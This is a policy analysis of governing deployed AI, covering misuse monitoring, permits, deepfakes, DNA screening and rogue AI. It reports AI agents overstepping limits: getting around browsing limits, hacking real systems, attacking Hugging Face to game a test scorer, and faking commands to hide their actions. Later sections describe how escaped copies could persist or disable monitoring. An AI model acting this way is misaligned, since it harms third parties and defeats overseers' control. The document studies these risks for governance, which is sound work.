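Child abuse images are the easiest case for monitoring because hardly any other misuse of AI leaves such clear evidence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American centre that collects them. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known images. A match leaves very little doubt about what the image is, and the image is illegal whatever the user says it is for.

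For hacking, the evidence usually comes later. Anthropic says it "disrupted" every operation in its misuse report, but several had already done a lot of damage. A Russian espionage group had copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, stole one victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another break-in, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A review that takes days can end a campaign like that, but only after the first victims' data has been stolen.

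Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos. That is mildly encouraging, but the public could use Fable for only about two of the nine months the report covers (December 2025 to August 2026), and the report includes only misuse that Anthropic caught.

### How long detection takes

Some of the best evidence about delay comes from developers' own tests, where the company has the records and no user is trying to hide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one test in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form as though it were a person who might know something about a case.

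Anthropic discovered on September 28 that its model had sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police 72 days earlier, and it told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Long before Anthropic discovered the tip, the receiving site's filter had limited the harm by marking it as spam, so nobody wasted time on it.

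Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several kinds of misconduct by Claude. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for the incident involving a police tip. Even so, it cut off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This was a blunt remedy, but it stopped the behaviour without anyone having to detect it first.

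A more serious set of incidents took even longer to find. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations, because a set-up mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such cases. The scan missed a fourth, from January, which was discovered in August while staff were gathering records for METR.

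Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. So a developer can search a very large archive for a few events, at least when it knows roughly what to look for. But this search came about seven months after the January break-in.

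Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have caught the police tip, because that test was supposed to use real websites.

Outside testers have also found gaps in a leading developer's internal monitoring, but outsiders often see only what a developer gives them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

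### Twenty ways to govern a running model

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) assesses how much of this technology exists by rating the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven enforce limits. Ansari drew on academic papers and on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less depth, Amazon. Where sources disagreed about how ready a mechanism was, he took the more cautious view.

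| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use in some form | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request, filtering outputs, limiting request rates, switching a model off |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Secure hardware that proves which code ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

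The count of fifteen ready mechanisms out of twenty is less impressive than it sounds, because a mechanism counts as ready if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, even if a regulator couldn't yet rely on it. For example, providers publish the results of tests of their models' abilities, but publishing the results doesn't independently prove that they are right.

Ansari then considered who might try to defeat each mechanism: a developer, a deployer, a user, or someone who retrains the model, each at three levels of capability. Output filters were adequate in only two of these twelve situations, partly effective in five and inadequate in five. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Whoever controls the servers can falsify the logs and remove the filters, so monitoring by a host can protect the public from the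 host's users, but an outside party has to monitor the host.

The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed with Ansari on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Ansari acknowledges that seven is a very small sample. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two mechanisms, which were signed records of an AI agent's actions and the practice of reading a model's written reasoning. If the second rater was right about both, thirteen mechanisms are in commercial use.

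### The cost to privacy

A host has to screen all 10 million requests to find 100 harmful ones among them. Those requests include people's questions about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies' unreleased code. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

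Anthropic's misuse report shows how much a host can learn. Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic could see them. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of one person. Another had revealed working passwords from several large companies. These customers thought they were using Kimi and had no reason to expect an American company to read their data. Anthropic also suggests that the secrets scientists accidentally reveal to Claude could help governments prepare for biological threats. It may well be right, but a less scrupulous government could use the same access to look for dissidents or journalists' sources.

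Identity checks add to the risk. Under its privacy policy, Anthropic may collect identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances, and a thief could steal these from the company or a contractor.

The usual reply to privacy concerns is that software does most of the screening and companies delete their logs fairly soon. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its logs for 90. OpenAI also lets some customers opt out of content storage entirely, which protects a law firm's clients, for example, but leaves investigators nothing to review later. Anthropic says researchers linked to hostile states have abused such no-retention arrangements, among other methods, to evade its controls. It argues that companies hosting AI models need identity checks and some retained data to offer advanced biology capabilities safely.

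If logs are kept only briefly, they can also be deleted before anyone detects a problem. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and about seven months to find the January break-in, and both were in its own test records, which it could keep as long as it liked. If a customer's agent had done the same things and detection had taken as long, a 30-day log would have been deleted before anyone checked it.

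The privacy objection is therefore a strong argument against keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely, but a weaker one against keeping some records of how people use the most dangerous models. Google already has a separate 60-day retention tier for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. A host could go further and let users of its weaker models opt out of retention, while requiring it for models that can write exploits or help an expert alter a virus. Faster detection would also help, because a host that finds misuse within a week has less reason to keep a year of conversations.

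## Can rules on particular uses reduce harm when the model itself is out of reach?

A criminal who uses GLM-5.3 on a home computer won't appear in anyone's logs, but a model can seldom do much harm by itself. Governments and companies can still control the other things its use depends on. A driverless taxi needs a permit to use public roads, an AI that prescribes drugs needs a pharmacy willing to fill its prescriptions, and someone who designs a toxin with AI still has to obtain the DNA.

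| Use of AI | What it needs besides the model | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | A permit to use public roads | State motor vehicle departments |
| Prescribing drugs | Legal authority to prescribe, and a pharmacy | State regulators and pharmacists |
| Sexual deepfakes | An app or website, a way to take payment, somewhere to post the images | App stores, card companies, hosting firms, social networks |
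| Making a dangerous virus or toxin | Synthetic DNA and a laboratory | DNA suppliers |

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues use the term "adaptation" for reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. They group the measures by which step on the path to harm they interrupt. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes an attempt more likely to fail, and remedies limit the damage from attempts that succeed.

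Governments could deter terrorists from using AI to attack a power grid by agreeing to prosecute such attacks across borders. This counts as avoidance, even though punishment comes after the crime, because its main purpose is to put people off. Engineers could defend the grid by repairing flaws in its software before an attack, as Project Glasswing tried to do for software in general. Backup generators in hospitals would be a remedy. If someone swung an election with fake videos, the last resort would be to hold it again, and Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes.

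Most of these measures don't restrict people who use AI honestly. However, each kind of harm needs its own defence, which can be slow to build. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend adaptation alongside controls on models, and want developers to release models in stages so that everyone else has more time to adapt.

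### Resilience or non-proliferation

In 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They reject non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous models in few hands. One of their examples is a request for a persuasive email. Nothing in the request shows whether the email is for marketing or for a scam, so a filter on the model has little basis for blocking it. The recipient's email provider can at least check who sent it and where its links lead.

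The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls non-proliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". One leak of a model's weights can defeat it, whereas a society with many defences can withstand the loss of one. Toner's adaptation buffer, the few months before an ability reaches everyone, depends on much the same idea.

Resilience alone is not enough, because some harms are too large or too fast to absorb. Nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic the way a company can restore its files after a hack. Bernardi and colleagues largely concede this, writing that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them and that some damage could be permanent if nobody stops it early. For instance, if AI suddenly put huge numbers of people out of work, the resulting unrest would be harder to deal with than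 the first stages of automation.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that resilience includes acting before a disaster, and that stopping a would-be bioterrorist from buying DNA is also a defence outside the model. This is a good answer, but it somewhat weakens the contrast with non-proliferation, because DNA suppliers are a chokepoint too.

Their later essay also admits that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. Building it requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and they find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than changes to society at large. The essay warns that governments that don't invest will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. But this reluctance is also a reason for caution about their plan, since a country that gave up controls on models in the hope of becoming resilient could end up with neither. Their argument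 is convincing for scams, where each attack is small and people can learn from the last one. For pandemics, it seems much safer to have both resilience and controls on models.

### Waymo's freeway permit

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three of the taxis had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction zone and its cars hit nothing. The DMV still found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

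The DMV added a condition to Waymo's permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The condition will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reported. It applies only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them. Its taxis kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

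The permit gave the DMV control over essentially all of the use that worried it, because Waymo can't legally carry passengers in California without one and would have a hard time hiding a fleet of driverless cars. A permit can also restrict one part of a service without stopping the rest. The DMV could bar Waymo from freeways and leave its other routes running, whereas the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 took the whole model away from everyone.

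It's much less clear how much harm the bar avoided. When a scammer switches to another chatbot, the harm happens elsewhere, but when a passenger switches from a Waymo to a car with a human driver, the harm may increase. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, as Fortune reported in November. At that rate, if every passenger who lost a freeway ride travelled the same distance with a human driver instead, the bar would prevent 18 injury crashes for every 100 it caused.

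That calculation is probably too harsh on the DMV. The analysis is Waymo's own, and most of the miles behind it were on city streets, because the company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Some passengers will take a slower Waymo through the city. A car that is safe on average can still have a fault that endangers people working on the road. The bar gives Waymo a strong reason to repair that fault quickly, which may be worth a few weeks of extra human driving. If Waymo's cars turn out to be about as safe on freeways as in cities, the case for the bar gets weaker the longer it lasts.

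### Utah's AI prescriptions

California took away a permission after something went wrong, while Utah is granting one a little at a time. In October 2026 the state let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. Human supervision then loosens in three stages:

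| Prescriptions | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each one before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes two other pilots the state added at about the same time, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Another company, Doctronic, already had permission to renew nearly 200 common medicines with AI. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment.

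Reviews like these find common mistakes much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose that one prescription in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient. The chance that a doctor sees no such prescription at each stage is:

None in the first 100: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

None in the first 500: 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

A problem with the AI would probably go unnoticed until the weekly samples. That delay is tolerable for acne creams, which seldom do serious damage, but it would be alarming for blood thinners. The short list of treatments is therefore the more important protection, and it works without anyone having to understand the model. Nolla has no authority to prescribe an opioid, even if the AI malfunctions badly or a patient tricks it.

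Nearly all legal AI prescribing in Utah passes through this control point, because a pharmacist needs a valid prescription before handing over the drug. But such prescribing is only a small part of what people do with medical AI. Anyone can ask a chatbot about a rash or chest pain, and no permit is involved when they follow its advice or order pills from an illegal website. The acne pilot is also only two months old, so it is too early to judge its effect on patients. The state can extend the list if the pilot goes well, or stop with few people harmed if it goes badly.

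### Sexual deepfakes

Waymo and Nolla have to ask for permission because they want to do business openly, but people who make sexual deepfakes, which are fake nude or sexual images of real people, don't ask for it. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues were already citing these images and AI-generated images of child abuse as harms that open-weight models had caused.

The largest known episode involved a hosted model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Grok's developer, xAI, could have blocked these requests at any time. People outside the company could not change the model, so they tried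 other measures.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available. X first limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It is hard to say which of the pressures led to these changes, because they all came within two weeks. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still often produced such images, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

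App stores have been quicker to act against smaller companies. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people. Google then suspended 31 and Apple removed 28. Payment companies have similar power. Civitai, a site where people share customised image generators, banned generators made to depict real people in May 2025 under pressure from its card processor.

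In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models banned from Civitai to Hugging Face. Each one is a small file that adds a particular person's likeness to an open-weight image generator, so moving it takes minutes. "Nudification" websites have persisted too. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of them in August 2024, and about a year later ten were offline or no longer available in California. But in July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 85 such sites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month.

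Indicator also found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of those 85 sites. Those two companies could have disrupted about 73% of the sites, at least until the operators found other suppliers. An image made at home with a downloaded model doesn't pass through any such company, and nobody knows what share of all deepfakes are made this way. But the maker still has to share the image for others to see it. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act, a US law, has required social networks and similar sites to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law applies whichever model made the image, but the removal comes after people have seen it, and the law doesn't cover private group chats.

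These measures are weaker when people can switch to other tools, but they are still useful. Undressing someone in a photo with Grok took a single public reply, and many of the people who did it would probably not have installed an image generator on their own computer. Removing the easiest services likely prevents a lot of casual abuse, but it does much less to protect someone whose former partner is determined to humiliate her.

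An amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned nudification apps since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Companies that break the Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effects. It should at least make decisions easier for app stores and card companies, which no longer have to argue about whether such an app merely breaks their own policies. Anonymous operators outside Europe have much less to fear from the ban.

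### Screening DNA orders

Controls on engineered viruses have to come before the harm, because hardly anyone would want society to learn from its mistakes with them. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" in the biological threat chain, because almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic genetic material. Laboratories order this material from commercial suppliers, mostly for harmless research. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the material.

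AI can weaken the first of these checks. A research team led by Microsoft used protein design tools to rewrite known toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Thousands of the rewritten versions got past the screening software, the team reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). The design tools were open-source, so nobody could have withdrawn them. The team worked with the screening industry to fix the software instead.

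Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the repaired screening tools caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. They used computer predictions to judge which versions were likely to work, so the true detection rate for working toxins could be higher or lower. Better design tools may also make another repair necessary. Still, this is about the best example of adaptation keeping up with AI. A few organisations fixed a weakness that an open tool had created, and the fix protects against anyone who uses similar methods.

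The repair helps only with orders that somebody screens. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) cites a map of 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries. Of these, 69 are known to screen, 16 are known not to, and little is known about the rest. The screeners include the biggest firms, so they account for a much larger share of sales than of companies. Five firms that belong to an industry group committed to screening account for roughly 45% to 50% of the world's gene synthesis revenue. RAND found no verification of the group's long-standing claim that its members make up about 80% of the market, a figure that dates from 2009.

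If dangerous orders were spread among suppliers in the same way as ordinary ones, the share that screening caught would be:

With the low estimate: 0.45 × 0.97 ≈ 44%

With the industry's figure: 0.80 × 0.97 ≈ 78%

The real share is probably lower, because people with something to hide have a reason to choose suppliers that don't screen. IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It adds that incomplete screening can still deter people if they can't tell which suppliers screen.

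No law in the European Economic Area currently requires suppliers to screen orders, and the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to make screening compulsory is still under negotiation. RAND compared three policies over ten years. It estimated net benefits of about €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from a condition attached to EU research grants, and €4.6 billion from a law covering all suppliers. These amounts depend heavily on guesses about very rare disasters, and RAND's funding included a gift from Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work. The ranking is more believable than the amounts because wider coverage catches more orders and leaves a rejected buyer with fewer other suppliers to try.

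The United States has chosen the middle option for now. A policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026, requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government will test the screening software instead of relying on the companies' word. The policy would also require benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory to refuse any job that approved software had not authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

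Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The threat of losing a grant does not deter a terrorist who has none. Certified suppliers may screen all their customers, which would extend the policy's reach, but a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for checks that its competitors skip. NTI, which campaigns against biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. The major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, which would make their cheaper rivals bear the same costs.

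## What could stop an AI system that runs outside anyone's control?

Rules on permits, prescriptions and DNA orders assume that a person has decided to use AI. An AI system could also act against its operators' wishes on machines they don't control. It might copy itself there, or a thief might steal the model and then lose control of it. Such a system would have no reason to apply for a permit, but it would still need chips, electricity and a network connection that belong to someone.

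Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research organisation RAND, uses the term "rogue AI" in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* for a system that operates outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. The worst cases involve autonomous replication, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines as a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself independently.

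Some models have briefly escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' computers. These escapes are a serious security problem, but companies have so far managed to end them. A model that kept itself running for long on machines its developer couldn't reach could be much harder to stop. No such case has been publicly reported, and most of the evidence about the possibility comes from laboratory tests and thought experiments.

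### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of them got onto the internet and broke into the download site Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

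OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this at about the same time |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test |
| July 5 | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take it offline |
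| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to an attack on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect the two investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

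Hugging Face therefore dealt with the attack before the developer knew about it. By July 16 the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled stolen credentials and told the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous AI system but says that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face could still lock the intruder out, because that doesn't require knowing who sent it.

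OpenAI found the connection to the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. The alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the two companies might have taken much longer to share their findings.

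The delay is harder to excuse because there were earlier warnings, some of which OpenAI concedes "could have triggered an earlier response". Staff had seen agents get online in May. In early July, staff repaired the damage to one service and restarted the tests two days later.

Two outside groups that studied the agents' behaviour, METR and Redwood Research, found 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

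The agents were working toward a good score, and nothing in these findings suggests that they were trying to gain their freedom. That is only mildly reassuring, since this trivial goal led them to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copy four private collections of code. Some also tampered with the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that about 7% of the transcripts her team studied contained faked commands, in which an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

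The agents always depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. Four days later it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. If a developer can overlook a running model on its own servers, outsiders will have a harder time making sure they have found every copy on other people's servers.

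In the weeks after OpenAI's case, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### What lasting operation would take

A system that wanted to outlive its developer's attempts to stop it would need several things that the July agents either got from OpenAI or never had:

| Requirement | The agents in July | Who could deny it |
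|---|---|---|
| Model weights on outside machines | Ran on OpenAI's servers | The developer, unless the weights are already public |
| Chips | OpenAI supplied them | Cloud companies and owners of data centres |
| Money or stolen access | Used credentials that people had left exposed online | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and account holders |
| Time to make new copies | Active on the internet for less than two weeks | Anyone who can detect a copy and cut it off |

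In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not yet run outside anyone's control, because they lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Both obstacles look smaller now. The July agents kept a joint project going for days, passing discoveries on to agents that started later. They also used other people's credentials, and a stolen account has usually already passed its identity check. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that, in tests, models could break into computers and copy themselves.

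The costs of running a copy are not prohibitive. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which would just fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips. If each chip cost $2.50 an hour to rent, the bill would be:

16 × $2.50 × 24 = $960 a day, or about $350,000 a year

A capable system might earn enough to pay for its computing time by doing legitimate work online, or, if it were dishonest, it could steal the money or the computing time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such systems from outside, describes a hypothetical agent that earns rewards for reporting software flaws and uses the money to pay for its chips in cryptocurrency.

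Whether a group of copies grows or dies out depends on how fast they multiply and how long they last, much as with an infection:

Successors per copy = new copies made per day × days a copy survives

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of the AI system sets up another every ten days and survives for 30 days. It leaves three successors, so the population grows quickly. If cloud companies found and shut down each copy after five days, it would leave half a successor on average, and the population would shrink. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy at once, as long as they shut copies down faster than new ones appear.

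The average survival time can be misleading, because a few copies in a country that ignores requests for help might survive for years while the others last a week. A copy of the weights stored on a disk does nothing and attracts no attention, but somebody could start it again later.

### Is dependence on large servers a real obstacle?

Sceptics doubt that an escaped system could last, because it would be much larger than ordinary malware. A computer worm can be smaller than a photograph, while a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Few of the computers it might reach could run it. The best AI chips are mostly in large data centres, whose owners watch their electricity bills and expect payment. Running more copies would also increase the chance that someone noticed them.

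This is a good argument about today's largest models, but it weakens as smaller models catch up. Rahman assumed that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, which is at the slow end of the estimates in *The Closing Window*. At the fast end, it falls to a sixtieth. Developers can use these efficiency gains to build smaller models that are just as capable, and compressed models already run on home computers. An escaped system could not count on such improvements unless it made them itself or switched to a newer model, which it could download.

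An open-weight model also doesn't need to escape, because someone could download it and set it loose with instructions to keep copying itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro already hacks about as well as Mythos 5. Hacking is an important skill for staying in operation, though not the only one required.

Cotra fears that AI agents could hide inside an AI company, where they wouldn't need to find their own hardware. They could disable the monitoring while the company kept paying for the chips. In late August she wrote that leading models would probably be capable of this within six months, and that it might eventually lead to an AI takeover. This is her personal forecast, and the six months aren't over. The July agents got partway, reading 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios. They also set off the alert that exposed them, though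 Cotra says they weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

### Cutting off the machines

The most practical response to a runaway system is to cut off the machines it runs on, as companies already do with hackers. A cloud company can suspend the account that pays for the chips, disconnect a machine or cut its power. An internet provider can block traffic to known addresses. These measures cost little and do limited harm to other people, provided somebody knows which machines to cut off.

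That knowledge is usually scattered. The July agents also kept files and credentials in another person's account at a storage service, and took over software that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal, so each company could see only part of what they were doing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no one has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the organisations involved, and places runaway copying "at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address". The shutdown bill before Congress would not solve this, because a developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's server.

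Police have had some success against ordinary malware that spreads across borders. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a program that had given criminals access to more than a million computers. In April they used those servers to remove it from the infected machines, but criminals had rebuilt it by November. A similar operation against a rogue AI might gain valuable months. However, police could seize Emotet's central servers, and copies of an AI that made their own decisions might not have any.

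Governments could go further and ask many data centres to shut down together. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large sites, so this could stop much AI activity quickly. It would also stop hospitals' software and the AI models that defenders use to analyse an attack. A system that needs only 16 chips might be missed if it were running somewhere small, such as a university basement. The system's weights would remain on disks during the shutdown, so operators would have to search their machines before restarting them. *The Closing Window* warns that even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had done so.

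### Nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown and AI hunters

Vermeer considers a much worse emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. He examines three measures the United States might conceivably take quickly and alone.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, many chips might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding, which is roughly what many data centres are, would cut the pulse to a tenth of its strength. The explosions would probably also wreck power grids that people needed to fight back, and other nuclear powers might take them for the start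 of a war.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, and it might not work. The companies that carry most long-distance traffic could stop telling other networks how to reach them, but many of these companies are outside the United States. The US government might have a better chance of shutting down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. However, a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, along with important undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would still carry some. Any of these measures would slow the AI's spread without removing it, and people would then have to search for the copies without the internet.

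Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. One kind of program would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue system. These programs could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever chips it could find, and this advantage might be decisive. But a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control. Vermeer considers this approach more likely to work than the other two, though nobody has built such tools and he calls the idea highly speculative.

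Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention essential. This is convincing for the emergency he describes, but it applies much less to the early days of an escape, when there may be only a few copies in known places. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better wherever officials can identify specific targets.

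He also recommends that governments plan with other countries and with companies before a crisis, because there would be no time to start during one. That plan should include how to work out who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker correctly emerged as a key need. In July it took nine days from the first break-in to connect the attack to OpenAI, even though both companies were willing to share what they knew. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a foreign army's hackers could retaliate against the wrong country in less than nine days.

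## What can only be reached through the developer?

The research model that caused most of the damage to Hugging Face in July 2026 had no customers, so no app store, cloud reseller or licensing office controlled how it ran. Only OpenAI could have stopped it before it escaped. OpenAI has since acknowledged, while preparing its Astra model, that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions "applies to both internal development and external deployment".

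Developers also decide how to train a model, how well to guard its weights and whether to build the next one. Controls on deployed systems come too late to affect these decisions. A filter can block some of a deceptive model's answers, but it can't remove the tendency to deceive, which comes from training. A government can order a host to switch a model off, but thieves who have already copied the weights can still run it.

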